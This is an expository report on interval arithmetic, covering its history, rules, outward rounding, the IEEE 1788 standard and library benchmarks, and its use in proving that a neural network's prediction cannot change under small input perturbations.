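# Interval arithmetic and its use in verifying neural networks

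## What interval arithmetic is for and where it came from

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, and each operation uses these bounds to compute new ones that are guaranteed to enclose the true answer. The American mathematician Ramon Moore began developing it in 1958, mainly to keep track of errors in computer calculations. Mathematicians have since used it in proofs, and physicists have used it to analyze experiments. Since the 2010s, researchers have also used it to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change the network's answer.

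An expression that the German numerical analyst Siegfried Rump constructed in 1983 and published in 1988 shows why anyone would want such bounds:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), at a = 77617 and b = 33096.

Rump (2010) recounts that on the IBM mainframes of the day, single precision (about 8 decimal digits) gave 1.172603, double precision (about 17) gave 1.1726039400531, and extended precision (about 34) gave 1.172603940053178. People usually check a doubtful result by repeating the calculation with more digits, and here both repetitions appeared to confirm the first result. The true value is −0.827396, so all three results had the wrong sign.

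The two inputs satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1 exactly, and substituting this into the formula reduces everything before the last fraction to −2. So f equals a/(2b) − 2. To calculate f directly, however, the machine must subtract numbers of about 8 × 10³⁶ from one another and retain a 2 in the thirty-seventh digit, and none of the three formats holds thirty-seven digits. In all three, the rounded terms happened to cancel to 0, which left a/(2b), or 1.1726.

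The example no longer works as printed. Loh and Walster (2002), in *Rump's Example Revisited*, noted that many modern computers do not reproduce it, and rewrote the expression so that the misleading agreement returns under IEEE 754, the standard that almost all present processors follow for arithmetic with a fixed number of digits. When Cook (2019) ran the original on a current machine, the three precisions gave three different answers, the first of them near −1.86 × 10³⁰, which would at least make a user suspicious. Rump's own replacement is shorter:

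f = 21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

With the same a and b, and each power computed by repeated multiplication, the expression again yields 1.1726 in single, double and extended precision. The same substitution shows that the true value is again a/(2b) − 2.

Interval arithmetic would not have found −0.827396 either. In today's double precision, neighbouring machine numbers around 8 × 10³⁶ are about 10²¹ apart, so the bounds on the original expression would be at least that far apart. Bounds that wide are useless as an answer, but no reader would mistake them for a precise result such as 1.17. Hayes (2003) writes in *A Lucid Interval* that the method does not directly improve accuracy, but supplies for every number "a certificate of accuracy—or the lack of it."

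Rump's survey gives a milder example. The equation x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0 has a root very close to −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. In double precision, the schoolbook formula returns −0.745 × 10⁻⁸ without any warning. In interval arithmetic, the same formula returns [−1.491, −0.745] × 10⁻⁸, which contains the root but is too wide to guarantee even one digit. Rump does not count this as a success for intervals. The remedy is a different formula for the root of smaller magnitude, and that formula also works well in ordinary arithmetic. The wide interval does not prove that the problem itself is sensitive to small errors, since interval methods can introduce extra width.

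### Three sources of error

A computed number may be off because of inexact data as well as rounding. Moore (1968) remarks in *Practical aspects of interval computation* that most calculations begin with quantities known only to a certain accuracy. Hayes gives the example of a surveyor who is sure that a rectangular field is between 68 and 72 metres long and between 49 and 51 metres wide. Even with exact multiplication, the surveyor can conclude only that the area lies between 68 × 49 = 3,332 and 72 × 51 = 3,672 square metres.

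Rounding errors arise because a machine stores each number with a limited number of digits. The fraction 1/10, for instance, has no finite binary form. Hayes describes how this contributed to a Patriot missile battery's failure to intercept a Scud missile in Saudi Arabia on 25 February 1991. The Scud killed twenty-eight soldiers. The battery's control system counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value of 1/10 that was too small by about one part in ten million. Over four days the clock drifted by a third of a second, and together with other quirks of the software this threw off the Scud's predicted position by almost 700 metres. Hayes cautions that many Patriots missed for unrelated reasons, and that the deeper fault was a design that could not tolerate a small timing error.

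The third source is stopping an infinite process early. Many mathematical quantities are the limit of infinitely many steps, but a computer can carry out only finitely many. The number e, for example, is the sum 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120 + … Stopping after 1/120 gives about 2.71667, which is too low. But one can prove that the remaining terms add up to less than 1/600, so e must lie in [2.71666, 2.71834].

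Because all three kinds of error are represented as a distance between two bounds, one calculation can track them together, but it cannot reveal errors in the mathematical model. Moore tells of a physicist who doubted some computed results and suspected accumulated rounding. Analysing the rounding by hand would have taken a long time, so they repeated the computation with intervals. The bounds showed that rounding had affected no result by more than one unit in the sixth decimal digit. This ruled out rounding as the cause, and it later turned out that the equations described the physical process inadequately.

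### The vocabulary

An *interval* is the set of all real numbers from a lower bound to an upper bound, both included, written [a, b]. Its *width* is b − a. An exactly known number such as 2 counts as the interval [2, 2], which has width zero. A *box* is a list of intervals, one for each of several quantities. The surveyor's length and width form the box [68, 72] × [49, 51], which is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes when width is plotted against length. A box for 784 quantities is the equivalent shape in 784 dimensions.

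An *enclosure* is an interval or other set that is certain to contain every possible true value. A method is *sound* if its bounds always contain the true values, so that whatever it proves is true. Bounds are *tight* if they lie close to the true range. For the field, the true range of the area is [3332, 3672]. The interval [0, 10000] is also an enclosure, and a sound method might produce it, but it is too wide to help a buyer much. The interval [3400, 3600] is narrower but is not an enclosure, because the field may measure 68 by 49, which gives an area of 3332.

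Soundness matters more than tightness. Loose bounds may leave a true statement unproved, in which case one can try a better method, but unsound bounds may lead to a "proof" of a false statement. On a computer, soundness depends on details such as rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and a program that neglects them can still produce convincing intervals.

A claim to enclose the true value is easier to refute than an approximation. Rump's example is π. If a program returns 3.14159265358978, few people would object, because the last digit of an approximation is often off. If it returns the interval [3.14159265358978, 3.14159265358979], the program has an error, because π lies just above the upper end. George Corliss, one of the colleagues who contributed to the memorial *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), once spent a summer on errors of this kind. He found over a hundred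 places where a result that should have contained 0 came out as something like [1, 2] × 10⁻¹⁶. In ordinary arithmetic, he would have accepted a number that small as a correct zero.

### Moore's predecessors

Several people invented interval arithmetic before Moore. In 1931, soon after her doctorate at Cambridge, Rosalind Cicely Young published an algebra of "many-valued quantities", with rules for calculating with intervals and other sets of real numbers. She did not have machines in mind, but Paul Dwyer of the University of Michigan described "range numbers" with digital computation in view in his 1951 textbook on linear algebra. Mieczysław Warmus in Poland defined interval operations again in 1956. According to Rump, all three had the operations, but no proper rounding of the endpoints and no applications. Sergey Shary's contribution to the memorial says that Russian mathematicians, including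 Bradis and Kantorovich, had also occasionally come up with interval methods since the 1920s, but had not founded a school.

Teruo Sunaga went much further in his master's thesis at the University of Tokyo, which he finished on 29 February 1956. The thesis contains outward-rounded bounds and the principle that makes the method sound, which is that evaluating a formula on intervals encloses every value the formula can take on them. It also covers subdividing an interval to sharpen the bounds, an interval version of Newton's method for solving equations, enclosures of definite integrals, and differential equations. Most of the field's later methods appear there in some form. But the thesis was handwritten in Japanese, and its English summary, *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (Sunaga, 1958), appeared in the memoirs of a Japanese research association,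 which few numerical analysts read.

Moore recalled that he had the idea in the spring of 1958, and on that basis Rump gives priority to Sunaga. It is less clear whether Sunaga influenced Moore. Hayes describes Warmus, Sunaga and Moore as working independently and almost at the same time. Anguelov and Markov (2018), in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, cite a private communication that Moore and his doctoral adviser, George Forsythe, learned of Sunaga's paper shortly after it appeared. Both accounts can be true if Moore had the idea first and read Sunaga's paper while developing it.

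### What Moore added

Moore came to the problem from computing. After a physics degree at Berkeley he worked at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, where some of the first electronic computers stood and where he learned about programming from John von Neumann, and then at the weapons laboratory in Livermore. In 1956 he joined the research laboratories of the aircraft and missile company Lockheed. (Two colleagues remembered the year as 1958, but Moore's own curriculum vitae has 1956.)

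Moore set out the programme in two Lockheed reports in 1959. He wrote the first, on automatic error analysis, alone, and the second, "Interval Analysis I", with C. T. Yang that September. Lockheed's *General Research in Flight Sciences* (1960) reprinted the second. The second report's introduction contrasts the finite sequence of inexact operations that a computer performs with the infinite sequence of exact operations that an exact solution often requires. People usually computed first and analysed the error separately, if at all. Moore and Yang proposed an arithmetic that computes a solution and bounds its error at the same time. The resulting interval contains the exact solution by construction, so its midpoint can serve as the approximation and its endpoints give the possible error.

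They then posed two problems for a continuous function f on an interval [a, b]. The first was to find its definite integral, and the second was to find its image f([a, b]), the set of all values f takes on that interval. They proved that interval calculations can approximate both for functions built from the four arithmetic operations. They left differential equations and actual machine runs to later reports.

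Forsythe, a professor at Stanford and a consultant to Lockheed, saw a paper in which Moore had assembled the tools for solving differential equations with intervals, and persuaded him to turn it into a doctoral dissertation. Beebe (2026), in *A Bibliography of Publications of Ramon E. Moore*, dates the dissertation to November 1962, but Stanford awarded the degree in 1963, so "Moore 1962" and "Moore 1963" are usually the same work. The book *Interval Analysis*, which grew out of the dissertation, came out in 1966.

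Compared with Sunaga's thesis, Moore's work was original more for putting interval arithmetic on a computer and making other people want to use it than for its mathematics. In the memorial, Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster credit him with the first practical general-purpose interval program, which solved ordinary differential equations. By 1964 it had a user's manual. It had always been possible to analyse the error of a particular computation by hand, but Moore's program did this automatically for each new problem. He also named the subject, according to Shary, and gave the first systematic account of it in his 1966 book.

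The book reached Karlsruhe and Novosibirsk, which both became lasting centres of research. The university at Karlsruhe had just acquired a new computer, and the computer centre and the manufacturer altered the hardware in three hours so that it could round downwards. Within a year, a colleague had added intervals to the programming language ALGOL. The mathematician Nikolai Yanenko bought a copy of the book on a trip abroad in 1968 and set up an interval group in Novosibirsk.

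Moore was open about the weaknesses of interval arithmetic. He showed early on, for example, that solving systems of linear equations by standard elimination, with intervals in place of numbers, gives bounds that are much too wide. According to Rump, some later advocates oversold intervals as a cure for everything in scientific computing, and the backlash left them underused even where they work well.

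### Neural networks and the robustness claim

In this report, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score for each class, such as "cat" or "stop sign". These raw scores are called *logits*, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

The function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its list of inputs x by a matrix W and adds a list of numbers b, giving Wx + b. Each unit in the layer therefore computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Between layers, many networks apply the *ReLU*, max(0, x), to each unit's value, which replaces negative values with 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, the layers would reduce to a single matrix product and shift. Training chooses the entries of W and b, which then stay fixed, so the trained network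 is a long but ordinary formula.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the parts. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and let the logits be h₁ for class A and 2h₂ + 0.1 for class B. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the hidden units are 0.4 and 0, the logits are 0.4 and 0.1, and the prediction is A.

A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary images and still give a wrong answer after a tiny change to the input, often one that a person would not notice. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change chosen to cause such an error. A claim that a network is robust to such changes must specify how large they can be. For an input x and a perturbation radius ε (epsilon), the claim is that the prediction stays the same for every input that differs from x by at most ε in each of its values.

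When ε = 0.1 in the small network, x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. Their sum never exceeds 1, so h₂ stays at 0 and the logit of B stays at 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, so the logit of A is at least 0.2 and the claim holds. When ε = 0.2, the claim fails because (0.4, 0.4) is an allowed input, and its logits are 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

The allowed inputs form a box, [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] for each input value xᵢ. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. If the margin is positive everywhere on the box, the network never predicts that rival class there. In the example, the margin ranges over [0.1, 0.5] when ε is 0.1 and falls as low as −0.1 when ε is 0.2. The robustness claim is therefore a statement about the range of a function over a box, with one function for each rival class. This is the first of Moore and Yang's two problems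 of 1959, with a box in place of the interval [a, b] and a network in place of f.

Testing individual inputs cannot prove the claim. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input values, so the box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, and the lowest margin need not even lie at a corner. A search may find an input that disproves the claim, but if it finds none, the claim remains open.

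An enclosure of the margin can prove that no input in the box changes the prediction, including inputs nobody tested. It does so if a sound method returns a lower bound above zero for every rival class. The proof doesn't need the exact range of the margin, which interval evaluation generally doesn't give. As Kearfott (2016) points out in *Interval Arithmetic*, evaluating a formula with intervals gives bounds on its range. If the true margin never falls below 0.1, a computed lower bound of 0.02 is enough to prove the claim, while a lower bound of −3 is also sound but too loose to prove it.

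## Calculating with intervals by hand and by machine

An interval calculation goes through the same steps as an ordinary one, but each operation takes intervals and returns an interval. Moore derives the rules for arithmetic from elementary facts about inequalities:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that 0 does not lie in [c, d].

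Subtraction pairs each interval's lower bound with the other's upper bound, because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible. For example, [5, 6] − [1, 3] = [5 − 3, 6 − 1] = [2, 5]. A negative factor can have the same effect in multiplication. The lower bound of [−2, 3] × [4, 5] = [−10, 15], for instance, is −2 times the upper bound of the other interval. A program rarely has to compute all four products of the bounds. Kulisch, in *Practical Interval Arithmetic*, sorts the operands by sign into nine cases, and in eight of them the signs alone determine which two products to compute. In the remaining case, both intervals extend to both sides of zero, and the program must compute all four products and compare them.

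Each rule returns exactly the set of results that two freely chosen numbers can produce. That makes [1, 2] − [1, 2] equal to [−1, 1], even if both intervals stand for the same unknown number, whose difference from itself is 0. (This is the dependency problem, which often makes the bounds on longer formulas too wide.)

### Dividing by an interval that contains zero

A program that doesn't check whether the divisor contains zero can return a plausible but wrong interval. Hayes gives the example [2, 4] ÷ [−1, 1]. The possible quotients are all numbers up to −2 and all numbers from 2 upwards. A program that uses only the quotients of the endpoints, which are −4, −2, 2 and 4, returns [−4, 4]. Half of that interval, between −2 and 2, consists of values that cannot occur. The interval also leaves out every possible quotient below −4 or above 4, such as 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

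The simplest remedy is to forbid such divisions. Kahan (1968), in *A More Complete Interval Arithmetic*, thought this inconvenient and unnecessary. He joined the two ends of the number line at a single point at infinity, forming a circle, and allowed "exterior" intervals that pass through that point. The exterior interval [2, −2] runs from 2 up through infinity and returns from below to −2, so the quotient is a single interval. Kulisch splits the divisor at zero and divides twice, which gives two pieces, (−∞, −2] and [2, +∞). The round brackets mean that infinity is a bound but not a member. If zero is only an endpoint of the divisor, one piece is enough, as in [2, 4] ÷ [0, 1] = [2, +∞).

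If a program must return a single ordinary interval for [2, 4] ÷ [−1, 1], it has to return the whole real line. That result is sound but useless, and it loses the gap between −2 and 2, where no quotient can lie. Some methods for solving equations use this gap to separate solutions.

### Functions

A function that never falls, such as the exponential function or the ReLU, takes its lowest value at the lower bound and its highest at the upper bound, so f([a, b]) = [f(a), f(b)]. For a function that never rises, the result is [f(b), f(a)]. If a continuous function rises in some places and falls in others, its range extends from the smallest to the largest of its values at the endpoints and at any turning points inside the interval. Hayes shows the error that results when a program ignores turning points. The sine of both 30° and 150° is 0.5, so the endpoints alone give [0.5, 0.5] for the sine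 of [30°, 150°]. The correct range is [0.5, 1], because the sine reaches 1 at 90°.

Squaring is the most common case. Over [−1, 1], x² falls from 1 to 0 and rises to 1 again, so its range is [0, 1]. Multiplying [−1, 1] by itself gives [−1, 1], because the multiplication rule includes −1 times 1, although x cannot be both at once. Moore therefore defines the square as a separate operation: [a², b²] for an interval without negative numbers, [b², a²] for one without positive numbers, and [0, max(a², b²)] for one that contains both. Kahan does the same for all whole-number powers.

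For x in [−1, 1], the proper square gives [0, 1], while x × x gives [−1, 1]. Both intervals enclose the true range of x², but the difference can decide whether a calculation succeeds, as it does for 1/(x² + 0.5). With the proper square, the denominator lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the result is about [0.67, 2]. With x × x, the denominator's interval is [−0.5, 1.5], which contains zero, so the division fails.

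### Why the result contains every true value

Replacing every operation in a formula with its interval version gives the formula's *natural interval extension*. The resulting interval encloses the formula's range. The proof of this is short, and every guarantee in the subject depends on it.

We break the formula into steps v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, each of which is an input or the result of one operation on earlier steps. The interval calculation has the same steps, with an interval Vₖ in place of each number vₖ. We claim that every vₖ lies in Vₖ whenever the input values lie in the input intervals.

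Each input lies in its interval because we chose it there. Suppose that every value computed before step k also lies in its interval, and that step k multiplies vᵢ by vⱼ. Then vₖ lies in Vₖ, because Vᵢ × Vⱼ contains the product of any member of Vᵢ with any member of Vⱼ. The same argument works for the other operations and for functions, so every value lies in its interval, including the last, which is the value of the formula. Since the choice of inputs was arbitrary, the final interval contains every value that the formula takes on the box.

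*Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic* (Revol, 2017) calls this the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic. *A framework to test interval arithmetic libraries and their IEEE 1788-2015 compliance* (Benet, Ferranti and Revol, 2023) also gives it as the commandment "Thou shalt not lie."

The proof requires each Vₖ to contain all possible results of its step, but Vₖ may contain other numbers too. A machine can therefore widen any interval along the way without losing the guarantee. The mathematical proof in *A noisy min-max game on trees* (2026) relies on this because it uses a Python package that sometimes returns a wider interval than necessary to save time. The wider interval contains the narrowest possible one, so the proof still holds.

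A similar induction proves *inclusion monotonicity*, which means that replacing the input intervals with intervals inside them gives a result inside the old one. Cutting a box into pieces and evaluating the formula on each can thus only improve the bounds. Moore warns that this property assumes exact endpoints. On a machine with limited digits, an interval in a sequence that should shrink at every step may extend beyond the previous one. His remedy is to keep only the intersection of each new interval with the previous one, and to stop when the interval no longer changes.

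### A recurrence in both directions

Moore demonstrates the method on a textbook example, the integrals

Iₙ = (1/e) ∫₀¹ xⁿ eˣ dx.

The first integral is I₀ = 1 − 1/e = 0.63212…, and integration by parts gives the others through the rule Iₙ = 1 − n Iₙ₋₁. Suppose we know only the first two decimals of I₀. The table shows the ordinary calculation from 0.63, the interval calculation from [0.63, 0.64], and a third calculation that starts at the bottom of the table and works upwards.

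| n | True value | Ordinary, forward | Intervals, forward | Intervals, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6321206 | 0.63 | [0.63, 0.64] | [0.6321190, 0.6321211] |
| 1 | 0.3678794 | 0.37 | [0.36, 0.37] | [0.3678789, 0.3678810] |
| 2 | 0.2642411 | 0.26 | [0.26, 0.28] | [0.2642380, 0.2642421] |
| 3 | 0.2072766 | 0.22 | [0.16, 0.22] | [0.2072738, 0.2072858] |
| 4 | 0.1708934 | 0.12 | [0.12, 0.36] | [0.1708571, 0.1709048] |
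| 5 | 0.1455329 | 0.40 | [−0.8, 0.4] | [0.1454761, 0.1457143] |
| 6 | 0.1268024 | −1.4 | [−1.4, 5.8] | [0.1257142, 0.1271429] |
| 7 | 0.1123835 | 10.8 | [−39.6, 10.8] | [0.11, 0.12] |

The ordinary calculation ends at 10.8, almost a hundred times the true value. The interval calculation loses accuracy just as fast, but the growing width makes the loss visible. Each forward step multiplies the width by n, so after seven steps the initial width of 0.01 has grown by a factor of 1 × 2 × … × 7 = 5040, to 50.4. None of this growth is overestimation, because each step uses the previous value only once. The seven steps together amount to subtracting 5040 × I₀ from a constant, so starting values between 0.63 and 0.64 lead to every result between −39.6 and 10.8.

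Using more digits only delays the problem. Moore repeated the calculation on a CDC 1604 computer, starting with about ten correct digits. The bounds for I₇ agreed to six decimals, but those for I₁₄ were about −0.91 and 8.67, although the true value is near 0.063.

The backward calculation uses the same rule solved for the earlier integral, Iₙ₋₁ = (1 − Iₙ)/n. Each step divides the width by n, so starting from [0.11, 0.12] for I₇ gives an interval for I₀ about 0.000002 wide. The calculation can start without any known digits of I₇, because eˣ/e is at most 1 on [0, 1] and Iₙ must therefore lie between 0 and 1/(n + 1). Moore started from this crude bound at n = 59 and obtained I₀ to ten decimals.

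### Rounding outward

So far the endpoints have been exact apart from a little rounding in the backward column. Suppose a machine keeps only one significant digit and has to add [0.1, 0.8] and [0.06, 0.08]. The exact sum is [0.16, 0.88]. If the machine rounds both ends to the nearest number it can store, it returns [0.2, 0.9], which leaves out 0.16, the sum of the permitted values 0.1 and 0.06. The machine has to use *outward rounding*, which rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up and gives [0.1, 0.9]. The induction above still holds however much this widens the interval.

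The IEEE 754 standard specifies rounding to the nearest number (the usual setting), downwards, upwards and towards zero. Interval addition rounds the sum of the lower bounds downwards and the sum of the upper bounds upwards.

Evaluating a whole formula in downward rounding mode, however, does not always give a lower bound. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, warns about expressions such as a − a × b. For example, when 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 is calculated with one digit, the product 0.16 rounds down to 0.1, and the difference becomes 0.9, which is more than the true value of 0.84. A lower bound for the difference needs an upper bound for the product, so the rounding direction has to change within the formula.

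Changing the rounding mode takes time. Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, put the slowdown at a factor of 10 to 100 on processors that keep the mode in a global setting and must empty their queue of half-finished operations whenever it changes. A program can avoid these changes by storing lower bounds with their signs reversed and leaving the processor in upward mode throughout. This works because rounding a number down is the same as changing its sign, rounding up and changing the sign back. With one digit, −0.88 rounds up to −0.8, so 0.88 rounds down to 0.8. According to *Testing interval arithmetic libraries, including their IEEE-1788 compliance* (Revol, Benet and colleagues, 2022), the C++ library GAOL gets tight bounds on the arithmetic operations using only upward rounding.

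Another way is to leave the processor on rounding to nearest and then move each endpoint outward to the next number that the machine can store. Rounding to nearest picks one of the two machine numbers on either side of the exact result, so one further step always reaches or passes it. The programs behind a proof in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026) use this method. It makes some intervals wider than necessary, since even 1 + 1, which the machine computes exactly, becomes an interval slightly wider than [2, 2].

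### Endpoints or midpoint and radius

A program can also store an interval as a midpoint m and a radius r, written ⟨m, r⟩, which stands for [m − r, m + r]. Addition adds the midpoints and the radii. For multiplication, Rump uses the standard rule

⟨m, r⟩ × ⟨n, s⟩ = ⟨mn, |m|s + r|n| + rs⟩.

This rule always encloses the true products, but the result can be too wide. The interval [0, 2] is ⟨1, 1⟩, and multiplying it by itself gives ⟨1, 3⟩, or [−2, 4], whereas the endpoint rule gives [0, 4]. Rump proves that the radius is never more than 1.5 times the true one, and this example reaches that bound. The excess is tiny for narrow intervals. If both radii are at most 1% of their midpoints, the result is at most 0.5% too wide.

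When results are rounded, the midpoint form sometimes gives a narrower interval than the endpoint form. Rump multiplies [1.2, 1.4] by [9.1, 9.3] in two-digit arithmetic. The endpoint rule gives [10, 14] after outward rounding, and the midpoint rule gives ⟨12, 1.7⟩, which is [10.3, 13.7].

The main advantage of midpoint form is speed on matrices. With endpoints, the program must check the signs of each pair of entries. In midpoint form, multiplying two interval matrices takes only a few ordinary matrix products, which almost every computer has very fast routines for. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* reports that Rump's method uses four ordinary matrix products and may overestimate by a factor of up to 1.5, while using nine products lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18.

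In calculations with hundreds of digits, the midpoint form also saves about half the work. The radius only has to give the size of the error, so it needs few digits. Arb, a C library by Fredrik Johansson, keeps 30 bits for the radius however long the midpoint is, as *Faster arbitrary-precision dot product and matrix multiplication* (2019) explains. Johansson reports in *Arb* (2016) that at high precision this takes barely more work than arithmetic without error bounds, while two full-length endpoints take twice as much.

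Endpoints are still the better choice for wide intervals, where the factor of 1.5 applies, and for half-lines such as [2, +∞), which have no midpoint.

### The standard and the libraries

Until 2015, libraries defined some interval expressions differently. All accepted that [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7], but they differed on [4, 6] ÷ [0, 1]. A working group agreed on definitions between 2008 and 2015, and IEEE (2015) published them as the standard IEEE 1788-2015. The standard allows for several mathematical models, called flavors, but defines only one, in which intervals are sets of real numbers and may be empty or unbounded.

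In this model, a function ignores inputs for which it has no value, so √[−1, 4] = √[0, 4] = [0, 2]. Revol shows how this can mislead. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that maps an interval into itself must map some point of the interval to itself. Evaluating √x − 1 on [−1, 4] gives [−1, 1], which lies inside [−1, 4], but it would be wrong to conclude that √x − 1 = x has a solution there. The theorem does not apply, because √x has no real value on part of the interval. The standard therefore attaches a *decoration* to each interval, a label that records whether every operation so far was defined and continuous on all of its input. In this example, the label would show that this condition was not met.

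For most operations, the standard requires the tightest interval that the machine can store. Kulisch (2015), who had taken part in the early work, complains in *Up-to-date Interval Arithmetic* that the standard adopts the special values of IEEE 754, such as −0 and "not a number", which make interval arithmetic clumsy. He also objects that the committee weakened his proposal for exact dot products (sums of products rounded only once, at the end) from a requirement to a recommendation.

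The standard has had the status "Inactive-Reserved" since 26 March 2026. IEEE gives this status to standards that have gone ten years without a revision. It does not imply any fault in the definitions, but the working group has no active project to update them. A simplified version from 2017 is still current. Maintaining the software has also been a problem. In 2017, Revol knew of only two libraries that complied with the standard, one for C++ and one for the free mathematics program Octave, and the developers of both had left academia.

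Tang, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *A Cross-Platform Benchmark for Interval Computation Libraries*, compared four older C and C++ libraries on 132 expressions, with a million inputs for each. They converted inputs and results to exact fractions and checked them with separate software. The times below are for ten million additions on Linux.

| Library and mode | How it rounds outward | Time | Wrong intervals |
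|---|---|---|---|
| filib | Steps to a neighbouring number | 67 ms | None found |
| filib++, "pred_succ" | Steps to a neighbouring number | 4 ms | None found |
| filib++, "multiplicative" | Multiplies by a factor slightly below or above 1 | 4 ms | None found |
| filib++, "native_switched" | Switches rounding modes | 18 ms | Four expressions |
| BIAS | Switches rounding modes | 328 ms | One mixed expression |
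| Boost | Switches rounding modes | 406 ms | Exponential and trigonometric functions |

Tang and colleagues recommend filib, the only one of the four interval libraries that was correct, reasonably fast and consistent across systems. The source code of filib++ dated from 2011 and that of BIAS from 2009.

Recent proofs mostly use other tools. *When Double Rounding is Correct* (2026) notes that MPFR, a C library, calculates with as many digits as the user wants and rounds every result correctly in the chosen direction, including results of functions such as the sine. MPFR is not an interval library, but programs can build intervals on it. The programs for *A Real K3 Automorphism with Most of Its Entropy in the Real Part* (2025) do so, and check before each division that the divisor interval does not contain zero. Arb has been part of the larger library FLINT since 2023. Benet and colleagues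 help to develop IntervalArithmetic.jl for the programming language Julia. The C++ collection Boost still includes an interval library that switches the rounding mode for each bound, so the 2021 findings are relevant to it.

### What goes wrong in practice

Errors can enter before the first operation. If a programmer writes the interval [0.1, 0.1], the compiler replaces each 0.1 with the nearest binary floating-point number, and the interval no longer contains 1/10. The result can then be wrong even if every later step is rounded correctly. The programmer can avoid this by dividing the interval [1, 1] by [10, 10], or by passing the constant as text to a function that converts it to an enclosing interval. The draft standard from IEEE (2014) specifies such a function.

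Compilers are a second source of trouble because they rearrange calculations to save time, assuming that the rounding mode never changes. If the lower and upper bounds both need x + y, a compiler may compute the sum once and use it for both. Revol and Théveny found in 2013 that compilers with default options, standard matrix routines and common systems for parallel computing all disregarded the rounding mode. When several threads share one rounding mode, one thread may change it while another is calculating. The programs for the 2026 prophet-inequality proof prevent the compiler from regrouping operations or merging a multiplication and an addition into one step, and they check the rounding mode before and after each major call.

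Changing the order of operations is usually harmless in interval arithmetic. In ordinary double precision, 1 + (2¹⁰⁰ − 2¹⁰⁰) gives 1, but (1 + 2¹⁰⁰) − 2¹⁰⁰ gives 0. With intervals, the second order gives [0, 2⁴⁸], which is very wide but contains the correct answer, 1. Reordering is dangerous in algorithms whose proof of correctness assumes a particular order.

Functions such as the exponential and the sine cause most of the errors in the benchmark. Boost set the rounding mode to "down" and then called the system's ordinary mathematical functions, but their internal approximations do not guarantee a lower bound in that mode. In some cases its lower bound exceeded its upper bound. Rounding such functions correctly is hard, because a value may lie so close to a machine number that the program needs many extra digits to tell which side it is on. Computing in a longer format and then rounding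 the result to a shorter one is not always safe either. For example, rounding 0.1449 to three decimals gives 0.145, and rounding that to two gives 0.15, although 0.14 is nearer to the original. *Fast Trigonometric Functions using the RLIBM Approach* (2025) avoids this error with an intermediate rounding that keeps track of whether digits were lost.

Printing the result is the last step that can introduce an error. Rounding the endpoints of a correct interval [0.16, 0.88] to the nearest tenth gives [0.2, 0.9], which leaves out the values below 0.2. Moore admits in a footnote that his program ignored the error of converting binary results to decimal, and one of the printed intervals in his table misses the true value. For I₁, which is exactly 1/e = 0.3678794411714…, the backward run from n = 59 printed the bounds 0.367879441165 and 0.367879441171, and the true value lies just above the upper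 bound. His correction, one unit in the eleventh digit at each end, brings it back inside. Programs that exchange intervals can avoid the problem by writing them in hexadecimal, which represents binary numbers exactly.

### How to test a library

Revol and colleagues recommend a simple test that requires no knowledge of how the library works. The tester picks many random points inside the input interval, computes the function there in ordinary arithmetic, and checks that the values lie in the output interval. This finds gross errors, such as overlooking a turning point of the sine. But a sine function that always returned [−1, 1] would pass, so the tester also needs reference intervals computed with more digits to see how much wider the library's intervals are.

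Random test points rarely include the difficult cases, so testers have to add them deliberately: zeros of both signs, infinities, angles close to a turning point, and values that are hard to round. Benet and colleagues generated many hard-to-round values and ran them on IntervalArithmetic.jl. The exponential and the sine passed every test. The cube root and the inverse hyperbolic tangent passed in double precision but failed some tests in other formats. The tests required the tightest possible interval, so a failure may mean only that the library's interval was a little too wide.

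Testing cannot cover every case, so certainty requires a formal proof of the code. One published list of inputs for the exponential function alone has 15,000 values, and because an interval has two endpoints, this gives as many as 225 million combinations.

### How to read a result

Suppose we want to prove that f is greater than a number t everywhere on a box. If the computed lower bound exceeds t, the claim is proved. If the upper bound is t or less, the claim is false at every point of the box. If t lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive. *Contact Geometry of the Restricted Three-Body Problem on S²* (2024) reduces the inequalities in its proof to two such tests in Arb, one on the lower endpoint and one on the upper.

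If a claim about all points of the box is undecided, evaluating f at a single point may still settle it. If the upper bound at that point, again computed with outward rounding, is t or less, the point is a counterexample and the claim is false.

Programs that compare intervals need care because an ordinary "if" has two branches, while an interval comparison has three possible outcomes. Hayes imagines a soldier who must fire a missile only if the target is within 5 kilometres, and whose computer gives the distance as [4, 6]. The target is possibly, but not certainly, in range. A program that tests for "certainly less than 5" and treats every other case as "out of range" draws a conclusion the interval does not support. Similarly, two quantities differ if the interval for their difference excludes 0, but if it contains 0, they may or may not be equal.

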